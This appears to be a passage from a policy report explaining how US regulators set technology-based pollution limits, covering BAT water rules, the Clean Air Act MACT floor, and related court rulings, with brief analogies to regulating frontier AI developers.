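The Texas operators also complained that EPA had not surveyed wells drilled before 1980, although wells produce more water as they age and so cost more to bring into compliance. The statute requires EPA to consider the age of equipment. EPA had used data from newer wells that produced equally little oil to estimate the effect on old wells, and had checked the results against individual operators in Texas. The Fifth Circuit considered this imperfect but good enough.

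EPA rejected reinjection in Cook Inlet, where the rock was generally unsuitable and the platforms stood in deeper water. It based the limits there on gas flotation instead, and they matched the offshore limits. Environmental groups objected that EPA had not made Cook Inlet a separate subcategory. The court replied that the law does not require identical limits within a group whose members differ greatly, and that formally regrouping them would only have added work.

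The two courts' decisions are easier to reconcile than their accounts of BAT. Reinjection was common practice on the coast, but offshore it would have been a costly change with side effects. Both courts also deferred to EPA. The Fifth Circuit asked only whether EPA's reasons met "minimal standards of rationality," and the Sixth Circuit refused to substitute its own policy judgment for EPA's.

Neither case is much of a test of basing a limit on the single best plant. In the offshore case, EPA did not base its limit on the plants with no discharge, and the court allowed that. In the coastal case, most plants, including the best, discharged nothing, so EPA could probably have reached the same limit by averaging the leaders. A harder test would be a technology that only one plant in its industry uses successfully.

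The meaning of "best" may matter more in the future. Both courts deferred to EPA's reasonable reading of the statute where the text was unclear, but the Supreme Court ended that form of deference in 2024. A court hearing these cases now would have to decide for itself what the word requires.

### When the best available technology is an old one

In 2019, EPA lost a case over its BAT limits for two kinds of power plant wastewater, which it had set at the 1982 BPT level. Coal-fired power plants produce several kinds of dirty water, much of it from flushing out ash or cleaning exhaust gas. The 1982 rules let them pipe it into a surface impoundment, a pond where solids sink to the bottom. These ponds remove little of the dissolved metals, such as selenium, and EPA itself described them in 2015 as "largely ineffective" against toxic pollutants.

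In the 2015 rule, EPA required better technology, including chemical and biological treatment and dry ash handling, for five of the six main kinds of wastewater. It kept ponds as BAT for leachate, the liquid that seeps through ash in a landfill or out of a pond, and for "legacy" wastewater, which plants had produced before a compliance date between 2020 and 2023. Both were significant sources of pollution, and leachate alone released more toxic pollution, weighted by toxicity, than the whole coal mining industry.

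Environmental groups sued, and the Fifth Circuit struck down both parts. The court said EPA was asking it to believe that ponds were "archaic and cutting-edge at the same time." EPA had rejected ponds for five kinds of wastewater because they would not bring reasonable further progress, but had chosen them for older wastewater of the same five kinds.

EPA defended its choice of ponds for legacy wastewater mainly by saying it lacked data. Most plants mixed different kinds of water in their ponds, and EPA did not know how well other treatments would work on the mixture. The court was not persuaded, because EPA had found several plants that already treated mixed water with chemicals that turn dissolved metals into solids, though it had no data on what they discharged. EPA also kept ponds for plants that did not mix their water. And if the data were too limited for a national limit, EPA could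 have set none and left the decision to permit writers, as it did for another kind of waste in the same rule.

EPA argued that the amounts of leachate were small compared with the industry's other discharges, and that stricter limits on those discharges already brought enough progress. Neither reason is one of the BAT factors. The court held that EPA cannot excuse a weak limit on one kind of waste by pointing to a strong limit on another.

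The court's judgment was narrower than its language. It did not tell EPA which technology to choose, and it allowed that BAT might sometimes equal an old BPT limit if EPA explained why in terms of the statute, for example because better treatment was too expensive. The court also noted that nothing suggested EPA had based its choice on the best-performing plant. The single-plant reading is probably most useful as a way for a court to reject a technology that is plainly among the worst, even if the court can't tell EPA exactly where the limit should be.

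### The 2024 power plant rule

EPA's *Supplemental Effluent Limitations Guidelines and Standards* (2024) replaced the rejected parts and tightened others. The rule covers leachate, legacy wastewater, water from cleaning exhaust gas and water used to move the ash that collects at the bottom of a boiler. It banned discharges of all of these except legacy wastewater and "unmanaged" leachate. The standard for other leachate thus went from one based on ponds to a ban on discharges in a single step. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Updates Power Plant Wastewater Discharge Regulations* (2026) defines unmanaged leachate as leachate that escapes from a landfill or pond without passing through a collection system. EPA limited the mercury and arsenic in it.

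EPA has since begun to retreat from the rule. In December 2025, it moved the latest deadline for the zero limits back five years, to 31 December 2034, citing growing demand and possible shortages of treatment equipment (EPA, 2025). It also gave plants until the end of 2031 to decide how to comply. According to the American Public Power Association's *EPA Finalizes Steam ELG Deadline Extension Rule*, EPA also offered temporary relief from enforcement until permits reflect the new dates.

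In May 2026 EPA proposed to change the limits for unmanaged leachate. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Effluent Limitations Guidelines and Standards* (2026), a submission from a group of former EPA staff, says the proposal would exempt coal-fired plants from the mercury and arsenic limits. Harvard EELP's *EPA Proposed to Revise Power Plant Effluent Limitation Guidelines and Standards* (2026) reports EPA's estimate that the change would save between $446 million and $1.09 billion a year. Under the Fifth Circuit's view of BAT, those savings alone would not justify the change. EPA would need to show that the industry as a whole cannot afford the limits, or that another factor in the statute weighs against the limits.

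EPA took comments until 17 June 2026 and does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. The 2024 limits remain legally in force, but some plants will have until the end of 2034 to meet the zero-discharge limits, more than 45 years after the last statutory deadline for BAT.

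## The MACT floor: the average of the top 12 percent

When Congress rewrote the law on toxic air pollutants in 1990, it put the benchmark into the statute. Section 112(d) of the Clean Air Act, unlike the water law's sections on BPT and BAT, mentions both an average and a best plant and fixes the size of the group to average. EPA still makes many choices in applying the formula, but it can't decide what share of an industry counts as the best.

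### What section 112(d) requires

Section 112(d)(2), in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, gives EPA a general duty to require "the maximum degree of reduction in emissions" that it determines is achievable for new or existing sources in a category, up to a complete ban on emissions. In deciding what is achievable, EPA must consider cost, energy use, and health and environmental effects unrelated to air quality. It may rely on changes to a plant's processes or materials, enclosed equipment, devices that capture or treat pollutants, and better working practices, but none of these measures may compromise a company's patents or trade secrets.

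On its own, this duty would look much like BAT. The D.C. Circuit (2007) quoted a Senate report that described the aim as the greatest reduction possible with the "best available control technology." But section 112(d)(3) adds minimums that EPA may exceed but not relax:

- **New sources:** the control "achieved in practice by the best controlled similar source."
- **Existing sources in a category of 30 or more:** the "average emission limitation achieved by the best performing 12 percent" of the sources for which EPA has emissions information.
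- **Existing sources in a category of fewer than 30:** the average achieved by the best five.

The two rules for existing sources differ slightly in which data they cover. In a large category, EPA uses the sources for which it "has" information. It doesn't have to measure every plant, so its choice of which plants to test can affect the result. In a small category, the rule also covers sources for which EPA "could reasonably obtain" information, so the agency has less excuse to ignore a plant it hasn't measured.

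The new-source rule refers to a "similar" source, which Wichers and colleagues read as letting EPA look outside the category. A cleaner plant in another category could then set the minimum if it is similar enough.

EPA calls these minimums the "MACT floor," where MACT stands for "maximum achievable control technology." EPA's *Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1994) notes that this phrase appears only in section 112(g), which deals with building and altering plants, and not in section 112(d). EPA applied it to the whole programme.

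### How Congress arrived at 12 percent

The Senate and the House initially disagreed about how strict the standard for existing plants should be. According to Wichers and colleagues, the Senate committee wanted existing plants to match the most stringent control that any similar plant had achieved. It suggested cutting particles by 95 percent and other pollutants by 90 percent from uncontrolled levels. A plant could do less only if the standard would close it or severely damage the business. The House bill had no percentage target and did not require existing plants to match the best performer. The House committee also warned that a strict limit in a plant's permit does not prove that the plant can meet it.

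The averaging formula came from the House. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants for Source Category* (1994), a rule for chemical plants, recounts how the numbers changed. Representative Cardiss Collins first proposed the average of the cleanest 10 percent, or of the cleanest three plants in a small category. A compromise amendment by Representative John Dingell changed this to 15 percent and five plants. The final law kept five plants but lowered the share to 12 percent.

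The 12 percent figure looks like a compromise between 10 and 15 percent, not the result of a study of how many plants are needed for a reliable average. Another legislature adopting this benchmark would have little reason to copy the exact share.

### Plants that improved too recently to count

The 12 percent rule leaves out some of the cleanest plants. Under a separate part of the Act, anyone who builds or substantially changes a major plant in an area that fails national air quality standards must meet the "lowest achievable emission rate." This is either the lowest rate that kind of source has achieved in practice or the toughest limit for it in any state's clean air plan, whichever is stricter. The state limit does not apply if the owner shows that it is unachievable.

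EPA must exclude a source from the 12 percent calculation if it first reached this rate shortly before the new standard. The excluded period starts 18 months before EPA proposes the standard or 30 months before it issues the final version, whichever date is later. For example, if EPA proposed a standard in January 2026 and issued it in January 2028, the two dates would be July 2024 and July 2025, so EPA would exclude sources that first reached the rate after July 2025.

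The statute gives no reason for the exclusion, but Wichers and colleagues infer one from its likely effect. Cost counts for much less in setting the lowest achievable rate than in setting other limits, and the rate keeps falling as controls improve. If many plants in an industry had recently had to meet that rate, they could sharply lower the average for everyone else, an effect the exclusion softens.

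This is plausible, and a company that installs excellent controls at one plant may also benefit, because it doesn't have to worry that doing so will immediately tighten the limit for its other plants. The drawback is that EPA has to ignore some of the newest evidence about what controls can do.

The exclusion doesn't apply to the best-five rule or to the floor for new sources. So a plant can be too recent to count toward the average and still set the minimum for every new plant.

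### An invented category of 50 plants

Suppose that a category has 50 plants and EPA has data on all of them. Twelve percent of 50 is six. The six cleanest plants emit 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 units of a pollutant per ton of product:

(2 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 7) ÷ 6 = 4.0

The floor is 4.0 units for existing plants and 2 units for new ones, before any allowance for variability. The plants that emit 5 and 7 units are among the six "best performers," but they emit more than the floor allows and must cut their emissions.

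"Average" can also mean the median, the midpoint of the group. The median here is 3.5, and the plant that emits 4 units would exceed that too.

If the category had only 25 plants, with the same leaders, EPA would average the best five:

(2 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 5) ÷ 5 = 3.4

The floor is stricter here because the plant emitting 7 units is left out of the average. But five plants out of 25 are 20 percent of the category, so in a small industry the best-five rule covers a larger share than 12 percent. In a category of five plants, the floor would be the average of the whole industry. A field with as few companies as frontier AI would come under this rule.

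Excluding recent improvers can change the result considerably. Suppose that, in the category of 50, the plant emitting 2 units has only just reached the lowest achievable rate. EPA removes it, leaving 49. Twelve percent of 49 is 5.88, which rounds up to six, so another plant joins the leading group. If that plant emits 8 units, the average rises from 4.0 to 5.0, while the new-source floor stays at 2.

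### What "average" means

Many companies objected to a floor that some of the top plants would fail. When EPA asked for comments on the chemical plant rule in 1994, it received about 55 letters, mostly from industry. Most of the industry commenters argued that the floor should be the level that every plant in the top 12 percent achieves. In the invented category, that would be 7 units instead of 4.0.

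EPA rejected this reading, arguing that Congress could easily have written "achieved by all sources" if it meant that. Some companies suggested that "average" meant averaging one plant's emissions over time, but the word doesn't appear in the new-source rule, and EPA saw no reason why Congress would want such averaging only for existing plants. EPA also noted that members of Congress had described the formula as an average of the top group, and that the water programme had long averaged the best plants the same way.

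EPA's reading is more natural. It also fits the purpose of the 1990 law, because Congress was frustrated with weak controls on toxic pollutants and wanted a strict minimum.

EPA kept some freedom by deciding that it could use the mean, the median or another reasonable measure of the middle of a group. In its example, five plants cut their emissions by 99, 98, 95, 94 and 93 percent. The mean is 95.8 percent and the median is 95 percent.

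This freedom affected the rule for medium-sized storage tanks at chemical plants. Only about 8 percent of the tanks had good controls, either a device that removed 90 percent of the vapour or a floating roof with a continuous seal, so the top 12 percent included some tanks with weaker controls or none. The mean would not have matched any known technology, so EPA used the median, which fell on a well-controlled tank. Under the reading that most of industry preferred, one of the poorly controlled tanks would have set the floor.

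### The floor first, then the cost

EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants From Coal- and Oil-Fired Electric* (2012), the agency's rule for power plants, describes two steps for setting standards under section 112(d). EPA first calculates the floor, and it may not consider cost when doing so. It must then consider stricter options, known as beyond-the-floor standards, looking for the greatest reduction in emissions achievable while taking account of cost, energy use and other environmental effects.

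Suppose a better filter would bring every existing plant in the invented category down to 3 units. EPA would have to consider requiring that level but could reject it as too expensive. It could not relax the floor of 4.0, even if many plants would struggle to pay for it. Under BPT, by contrast, EPA may reject a level of control if the cost is wholly out of proportion to the benefit, and under BAT it must make sure the industry can afford the limit.

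The case for ignoring cost at the first step is that real plants already operate at this level and stay in business. Cost therefore still has some influence on the floor, because owners considered it when they chose their controls. Ignoring cost at this step also keeps arguments about whether a limit is worth its cost from delaying the minimum. But the leading plants may have low emissions for reasons that others can't copy cheaply, such as cleaner fuel or newer equipment.

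EPA can deal with some of these differences by creating subcategories for classes, types and sizes of source. According to Wichers and colleagues, the Senate committee recommended separate subcategories for "problem sources" so that these sources would not weaken the standard for everyone else. But EPA has to write another standard for each new subcategory, and a subcategory can also give a favoured group an easier limit.

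For the storage tanks, EPA kept the floor after the second step. It estimated that the floor would cost $2.4 million a year and prevent 370 tonnes of emissions, or about $6,500 a tonne. A stricter option would have cost another $4 million a year and prevented less than 100 tonnes more, at $48,000 for each additional tonne.

### A real floor: mercury from coal-fired power plants

The power plant rule shows how far a real limit can be from the simple average. Cole (2011) set out the calculations in a memo for EPA, *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants (NESHAP) Maximum Achievable Control Technology*. The main group of coal-fired generating units had 1,082 members, and EPA had mercury data on 388. It ranked those 388 by their emissions and took the best 12 percent, or 47 units.

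For each of the 47, EPA used the lowest emissions that the unit had shown in testing. The mean of these results was 0.019 pounds of mercury per trillion Btu of heat from the coal. EPA then allowed for variability, using this formula:

limit = mean + t × √(s² × (1/N + 1/m))

Here s² is the variance (a measure of how spread out the test results are), N is the number of units, and m is the number of test runs averaged in a future compliance test. EPA chose the multiplier t so that a unit performing as well as the leaders would exceed the limit only once in 100 tests. Without this allowance, the leading units might exceed the limit half the time or more.

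The formula gave 1.13 pounds per trillion Btu, which EPA rounded up to a final floor of 1.2, about 60 times the mean. One reason for the gap is that the mean used only each unit's best result, while the variance also included its higher results. The best performers' average was therefore a poor guide to the limit that other plants had to meet. Companies and environmental groups have often disputed how large the allowance for variability should be.

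EPA also had to decide which units to take the top 12 percent of. For mercury it used the 388 units with data, but for most other pollutants it used all 1,082 units in the group, so the top 12 percent was 130 units. If it had done the same for mercury, the top 12 percent would have included many more of the dirtier units, and the floor would probably have been looser.

The result was odder for plants that burn low-grade coal close to the mine. This group had 36 units, so the 12 percent rule applied, but EPA had mercury data on only 11. Twelve percent of 11 is 1.32, which EPA rounded up to two. The two best performers averaged 1.07 pounds per trillion Btu, and the variability formula raised this to a floor of 10.6. EPA set a stricter, beyond-the-floor limit of 4.0.

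For units burning solid fuel made from oil, EPA averaged five. This group had only 11 units, so the best-five rule applied, and EPA had data on nine of them. EPA had data on a similar number of units in both groups, but it averaged two in one and five in the other because the choice of rule depends on the size of the whole group. The 12 percent rule can therefore rest on very little evidence when most of an industry is untested.

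For some metals, the calculated limit was lower than tests could reliably detect, so EPA replaced it with three times the typical detection level. For antimony, this raised the limit for existing coal units from 0.55 to 0.80 pounds per trillion Btu.

### Which source is best, and which is new

The new-source floor depends on one plant, but EPA still has to choose it. For mercury from the main group of coal units, Cole reports that EPA passed over the units with the lowest emissions because they were stokers, an old design that feeds coal onto a grate, and EPA did not consider them representative of the plants companies were building. It used the next cleanest unit instead. The resulting limit was 0.0002 pounds per gigawatt-hour of electricity, about 65 times stricter than the limit of 0.013 for existing units.

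For other pollutants, EPA passed over the cleanest unit because the agency had only one average test result for that unit, which was not enough to estimate variability. Sometimes the best unit had a few results that varied so widely that the formula produced a looser limit than the one for existing units, so EPA used the existing-source limit for new units too. Once the regulator allows for uncertainty, a benchmark based on the single best plant isn't always stricter than an average, because one plant usually provides less data.

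A source is new if its owner starts building or rebuilding it after EPA first proposes a standard that applies to it. This definition leaves open what happens when EPA replaces the standard, a question the D.C. Circuit considered in *United States Sugar Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). U.S. Sugar had spent $65 million on a Florida boiler that burned sugarcane waste and replaced three older, dirtier ones. The company started work in 2016 and finished in 2019, and the boiler met the strictest standards then in force.

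In 2020, EPA proposed tighter standards for some boilers. It planned to treat every boiler built after June 2010 as new, because it had proposed its earlier standards that month. One company's boiler already met the revised limits for existing boilers, but meeting the limits for new ones would have cost tens of millions of dollars.

The court ruled for the company, holding that a source is new only if construction starts after EPA proposes the standard in question. The main reason was that new sources must comply as soon as a standard takes effect, while existing ones get up to three years. An immediate deadline makes sense for owners who know the requirements before they build, but not for the owner of a boiler that is already built.

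The ruling gives companies some protection when they invest in the best controls of the day. It also lets a plant move from the strict group to the lenient one when EPA updates a standard, although the plant must still meet the limits for existing sources.

### When EPA is late, and when standards grow old

Congress expected EPA to miss deadlines, and section 112(j) penalizes companies when it does. If EPA is more than 18 months late with a standard, every major source in the category must apply for its own limit. The permitting authority, usually a state, then sets the limit at the level it believes EPA would have required, so EPA's delay doesn't let an industry avoid control altogether.

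Once a standard exists, section 112(d)(6) requires EPA to review it at least every eight years and revise it "as necessary," taking account of developments in "practices, processes, and control technologies." The text doesn't require EPA to recalculate the average of the best 12 percent. If it did, each standard could be stricter than the last, because plants that cut emissions to meet one floor would bring down the average used to set the next.

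EPA may use old data even when it has to replace a faulty standard. In the sugar company's case, environmental groups objected that EPA had based 34 replacement standards on data from around 2013 and ignored newer figures that would have made some of the limits stricter. EPA wanted the replacements to be consistent with 168 other boiler standards that were still valid and used the same data. The D.C. Circuit upheld this choice, even though the new standards, issued in 2022, reflected what the best boilers had achieved about a decade earlier.

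### Checking the remaining risk

A floor based on the best plants doesn't measure whether those plants are safe, so section 112(f) requires EPA to check the remaining risk later. EPA normally has eight years to do this, but Congress allowed nine for the earliest standards.

The one-in-a-million figure for carcinogens refers to the lifetime risk of the person most exposed to a source's emissions. Wichers and colleagues point out that it only triggers EPA's duty to issue a further standard. EPA doesn't have to bring the risk below that level, and the law preserves the more flexible approach to acceptable risk that EPA adopted in 1989.

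Existing sources normally have 90 days to comply with the further standard. EPA can give a plant up to two years after the standard takes effect if the plant needs the time to install controls and protects people from immediate danger in the meantime.

Congress had not settled how to measure these risks. The 1990 law called for a National Academy of Sciences study of EPA's methods, a commission on risk, and an EPA report on the risks that would remain after MACT.

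### The weaker standard for small sources

For area sources, section 112(d)(5) lets EPA require generally available technology or "management practices" instead of MACT. If EPA does so, it doesn't have to review the remaining risk later.

But many small sources can together do a lot of harm, so Congress told EPA to regulate enough categories to cover 90 percent of area-source emissions of the 30 pollutants that most threaten health in cities. EPA also had to plan for a 75 percent cut in cancer cases caused by these sources.

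Congress set a stricter rule for seven pollutants and groups of pollutants, including mercury and PCBs, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. For each one, EPA must apply MACT or a standard based on a safe health threshold to the sources of at least 90 percent of emissions. A small source of these pollutants may therefore have to meet the same kind of standard as a large one.

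## How courts decide what the best performers achieve

Congress fixed the share of plants that count as the best but did not explain how to work out what those plants achieve. EPA rarely has complete data, emissions vary from day to day, and a plant may be clean for reasons that its competitors can't copy. Companies and environmental groups have argued over these problems in the D.C. Circuit, which hears challenges to EPA's national air standards. Some of the cases involve waste incinerators, which come under another section of the Clean Air Act. The floor provisions in the two sections are almost identical, so the court treats rulings on one as a guide to the other.

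### Achieved or achievable

In 1999 EPA issued limits for incinerators and kilns that burn hazardous waste, including 49 floors. The D.C. Circuit's *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2001) sets out how the agency calculated them. For each pollutant from existing sources, EPA took four steps:

1. It picked out the 12 percent of sources with the lowest emissions.
2. It identified the main control technology that the cleaner half of this group used.
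3. It added every other source with the same technology, provided that the equipment was well designed and properly run.
4. It set the floor at the worst emissions of any source in the enlarged group.

For new sources, EPA started from the technology of the single best source and then did the same.

Steps 3 and 4 can cancel most of the effect of step 1. In the invented category of 50 plants, the six cleanest averaged 4.0 units. Suppose all six use fabric filters, 14 other plants do too, and the dirtiest of these 20 emits 15 units. EPA's method would set the floor at 15 units, and none of the 20 would have to change anything.

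EPA relied mainly on its general duty to require the greatest reduction that is "achievable." It argued that floors had to be achievable too, at least for every source using the leaders' technology. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, pointed out that the floor provision instead refers to what the best sources have "achieved." The court agreed. Congress added the floor to limit EPA's judgment about what is achievable, so EPA can't relax it on the grounds that some sources would find it hard to meet.

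EPA also argued that the worst source's emissions showed how badly the best sources might sometimes perform. That would be reasonable if all sources with the same technology performed alike, but EPA's own documents suggested that they didn't. In one enlarged group, dioxin emissions ranged from 0.005 to 38.5 nanograms per cubic metre. Some fabric filters had much better fabric than others, and the waste and the quality of combustion also seemed to affect emissions. EPA had considered averaging the best 12 percent and adding an allowance for variability, but dropped the idea because it could not show that the other sources with the technology would meet the resulting standard. The court thought this strongly suggested that the best 12 percent really did perform better than the rest.

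The ruling barred EPA from basing a floor on the worst sources' results, but the agency could still use technology as a proxy for performance if it had substantial evidence that nothing else had much effect on emissions. It could also base a floor on the best sources' results in tests run under deliberately bad conditions. Operators had added metals and chlorine to the waste and detuned the controls in these tests so that their permits would cover a wide range of operation. The Sierra Club objected that normal emissions tended to be less than half as high. The court accepted the tests because they were the data EPA had and it saw no sign that they would stop the agency from identifying the best performers.

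A legal limit can be an even poorer guide to performance. In *National Association of Clean Water Agencies v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the D.C. Circuit's opinion on sewage incinerators, Judge Sentelle (2013) describes a 1999 case in which EPA had used state limits to estimate what medical waste incinerators achieved. Those limits averaged 5,227 parts per million, while emissions from incinerators with no controls averaged 2,770. The court rejected the limits as a meaningless proxy. In 2004 it let EPA use an older standard as a floor, but in that case the plant with the lowest long-term emissions had only just met the standard.

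EPA tried a different approach in its rule for brick and ceramics kilns, which the D.C. Circuit reviewed in *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007). For existing large brick kilns, EPA first proposed a floor based on the best control devices in use, including wet scrubbers. Brick makers objected that some kilns had no sewer for the scrubbers' wastewater, and that other leading devices would disrupt production. EPA then removed kilns with these devices from its ranking and based the floor on the next best device, the dry lime adsorber. It argued that it could consider what other kilns could feasibly install when deciding which kilns were "best performing."

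The court saw this as the argument it had rejected in 2001. EPA could not avoid the floor by redefining the best performers as those that everyone could match. The agency had also returned to using the worst-performing kiln with the chosen device to allow for variability. The judges struck down the whole rule and told EPA to take any disagreement with the law to Congress.

In some groups of kilns, even the best performers had few or no controls. EPA set no limit for some of these groups and told others to burn clean fuel, which they already did. The court rejected both approaches. In *National Lime Association v. EPA*, a 2000 case about cement plants, the court had held that EPA must set a limit for every listed pollutant, even if no plant uses technology to control it. EPA may substitute a work practice for a limit only when measuring emissions is impracticable, and it hadn't collected the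 emissions data for these kilns.

EPA can consider cost and feasibility at the second step, when it decides whether to go beyond the floor, and the court reviews that decision much more leniently than it reviews the floor itself. The D.C. Circuit's *American Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2016) dealt with about thirty challenges to EPA's rules for boilers and for commercial and industrial incinerators. EPA had declined to require one set of controls because they would cost about $230,000 for each extra ton they removed, and the court accepted that. EPA had also declined to require an option that cost $5,000 a ton, because it was unsure what equipment some kilns would need, and the court accepted that too.

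### Luck or effort

If EPA must count low emissions whatever technology a plant uses, it may also have to count them when the plant made no effort to reduce them. In *National Lime*, the court held that the Clean Air Act "nowhere suggests that this achievement must be the product of a specific intent." The Sierra Club also argued in that case that EPA's technology-based method missed plants that were clean because they used purer raw materials. The court thought this argument might have merit but did not decide it, because the Sierra Club had not properly raised it.

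In the brick case, the D.C. Circuit held that *National Lime* had already barred EPA from basing its floors on control devices alone. Clay is impractical to move over long distances, so companies build kilns near the mines that supply them, and a kiln's emissions depend partly on the local clay. EPA admitted this but argued that a plant "achieved" something only by taking deliberate steps, and that being near cleaner clay was "happenstance." Under the ruling, a kiln that uses dirtier clay may have to install expensive equipment to match the emissions of a kiln that uses cleaner clay and has no such equipment.

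In Sentelle's example, one incinerator receives sludge containing 100 units of a pollutant and emits 50, while another receives 30 units and emits 25. The first removes half of the pollutant and the second a sixth, but EPA ranks the second as the better performer because it emits less. Sewage authorities have to take whatever comes down the sewer, so they wanted EPA to allow for differences in their sludge. They had not argued that the law required a different way of ranking incinerators, so the court left EPA's method in place.

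There are good reasons to count luck. People near a plant breathe what comes out of it, however it got that way. EPA would also struggle to separate luck from effort. The city of Palo Alto in California reported very low mercury emissions from its sewage incinerator after it had helped write a state law against mercury in thermometers, made dentists catch the mercury from fillings, and collected old equipment from residents. Someone who looked only at the incinerator might have thought the city was lucky with its sludge. (EPA did not use the figures, because the city sent no supporting documents.)

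Judge Stephen Williams agreed with the result in the brick case but wrote separately about a paradox in the law. A floor based on what some plants have already achieved can be stricter than a standard based on what is achievable, though Congress assumed the reverse. A plant with the wrong raw material, or one that would be very expensive to refit, might find the floor prohibitively costly. EPA could not impose a limit that strict at the second step, when it decides what is achievable and takes cost into account.

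Williams's solution was to let EPA create subcategories, which he thought it could legitimately do to keep a sensible relation between what is "achieved" and what is "achievable." He added that subcategories must be reasonable and that some plants might still fail to meet the floor. This is probably the best available solution, because it allows for real differences without letting EPA ignore the best plants in each group. But it gives back to EPA some of the discretion that the floor was supposed to remove, since the agency decides which differences matter.

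### The upper prediction limit

Most of EPA's data on air emissions come from a short test in which technicians take three measurements, or runs, each lasting one to four hours, within a few days. A plant must meet its limit all the time, so EPA needs to estimate how much its emissions vary between tests. After the court rejected the use of the worst performers for this purpose, EPA turned to a statistical tool called the upper prediction limit. This is the formula behind the mercury floor for power plants. In the sewage incinerator rule it took this form:

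limit = mean + t × s × √(1/n + 1/m)

Here n is the number of test runs from the leading sources, and s is their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. As in the power plant formula, m is the number of runs in a compliance test, usually three. EPA sets the multiplier t for 99 percent confidence, and t is larger when n is smaller.

Suppose a category has three leading plants. In three test runs each, the cleanest emits 1, 2 and 3 units, the next emits 2, 3 and 4, and the last emits 3, 4 and 5. EPA uses all nine runs to set the existing-source floor but only the cleanest plant's three runs to set the new-source floor.

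| | Existing sources | New sources |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs (n) | 9 | 3 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Standard deviation (s) | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| Multiplier (t) | 2.90 | 6.96 |
| √(1/n + 1/m) | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Limit | 5.4 | 7.7 |

The cleanest plant has a lower mean and steadier results, but its limit is looser. With only three runs, EPA can't be sure how much the plant's emissions vary, so the formula adds a much larger allowance. The existing-source limit of 5.4 is also higher than any of the nine results.

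The same thing happened with one of the two main types of sewage incinerator. For sulphur dioxide, the best unit's test results ranged from 0.31 to 2.26, while the leading group's ranged from 0.31 to 40.32, with a mean of 9.38. Yet the formula produced a looser limit for new incinerators than for existing ones, for both sulphur dioxide and hydrogen chloride. EPA used the existing-source limits for new incinerators for both pollutants, as it did for some power plant limits.

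The Sierra Club argued that the upper prediction limit was neither an average nor a level any incinerator had achieved. Sentelle thought the method might be lawful, but EPA had defended its reading of "average" in a single sentence, and the court would not approve statistics it could not follow. The court was particularly doubtful about small datasets. If a few more tests could change the limit so much, EPA had to explain why a limit based on very few tests was a reasonable estimate. The court sent the method back for a better explanation but left the limits in force.

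The sewage authorities also objected that the formula can reflect only variation that appears in the data. According to their figures, sludge at one group of incinerators contained 62 milligrams of lead per kilogram in January 2009 and 123 in July. If all the tests took place in winter, the formula might miss the summer peak. EPA replied that the control devices removed most of the lead anyway, but it did not cite evidence for this until after it had finished the rule. The court told the agency to address this objection too.

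EPA answered the court's general concerns in a 15-page memorandum, explaining that a few short tests can't capture a plant's long-term performance and that the formula estimates it from the spread of the results. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit accepted the method for boilers and commercial incinerators. Environmental groups had shown that some floors were higher than any test result from the best performers. The court replied that this could easily happen when results vary widely, and that the gap was often tiny, in one case four millionths of a pound per million Btu of heat.

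The court was right that the allowance is not arbitrary, since it depends on the data. EPA's claim that the result is itself an average is less convincing. In the example above, the best estimate of the leaders' average is 3.0, and 5.4 is a level that a plant like them would rarely exceed in a test. Such a limit makes sense if a plant can be penalized for failing one test, but it is no longer the average that the statute's wording suggests. In 2016 the court also left open whether 99 percent was the right choice, which nobody had challenged, and whether the method suits small datasets, which EPA had asked for more time to work out.

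The court has allowed less leeway for breakdowns. In 2008 it struck down EPA's exemption for plants that are starting up, shutting down or malfunctioning, because the law requires limits to apply continuously. In 2014 it rejected a formal defence for unavoidable malfunctions, similar to the one EPA had given plants under the water law. For boilers, EPA left malfunctions out when it calculated the floor and promised to use its judgment about when to enforce the limits. The court upheld this in 2016, reasoning that the best-controlled source is unlikely to be one that has broken down.

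### A plant that does not exist

A plant that is excellent at controlling one pollutant may be poor at controlling another. EPA deals with this by ranking sources separately for each pollutant and setting a separate floor for each. The floors can add up to a combination that no real plant has achieved, as with these three invented plants:

| Plant | Mercury | Acid gas | Dust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
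| A | 1 | 9 | 6 | 16 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 8 | 17 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| New-source floor | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Without any allowance for variability, a new plant would have to match plant A on mercury, plant B on acid gas and plant C on dust. A regulator that scored AI developers on separate safety measures could likewise end up with a standard that combines the best results of different developers.

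This happened in the boiler and incinerator rules. No existing boiler met all the floors for new boilers burning heavy oil, and none met all the floors for existing boilers that feed coal onto a grate. Of 28 small, remote incinerators, two met every limit for existing units and none met every limit for new ones. Companies argued that Congress had based the floor on the best actual "source" or "unit," and that EPA had invented a "hypothetical composite."

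The D.C. Circuit ruled for EPA. Congress had not specified how to decide which unit is best, and it had asked for the greatest reduction in each listed pollutant, so the court found it reasonable to rank units separately for each pollutant. It also thought the alternatives were worse. If EPA chose the plant with the lowest total emissions, it would pick plant C in the table, and new plants would face a strict limit on dust and a lenient one on mercury for no good reason. If EPA gave more weight to the most dangerous pollutants, it would have to compare their risks, which Congress had designed the floor to avoid.

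The court recognised one possible exception, for cases where a plant can't use two control technologies together and has to choose between, for example, low dust and low carbon monoxide. A senator had told Congress in 1990 that EPA should then choose the technology that is better overall. The companies did not identify any such conflict, and EPA had found no technical reason why a plant couldn't combine the controls.

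This is a good answer when plants do well because of their equipment, since a company can buy a mercury control and a dust control and install both. It is weaker when they do well because of what they burn. The operators of the small incinerators complained that the "best" unit for each pollutant had been burning waste with little of that pollutant on the day of the test. If so, a composite floor would require waste that happened to be low in several pollutants at once. The court rejected the complaint mainly because the operators had no evidence that the limits were infeasible, so the complaint might have been stronger with such evidence.

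The ruling also relied on the deference to agencies that the Supreme Court ended in 2024. The 2024 decision did not overturn earlier rulings, but courts would give EPA's interpretation less weight in a new dispute about what "best" means.

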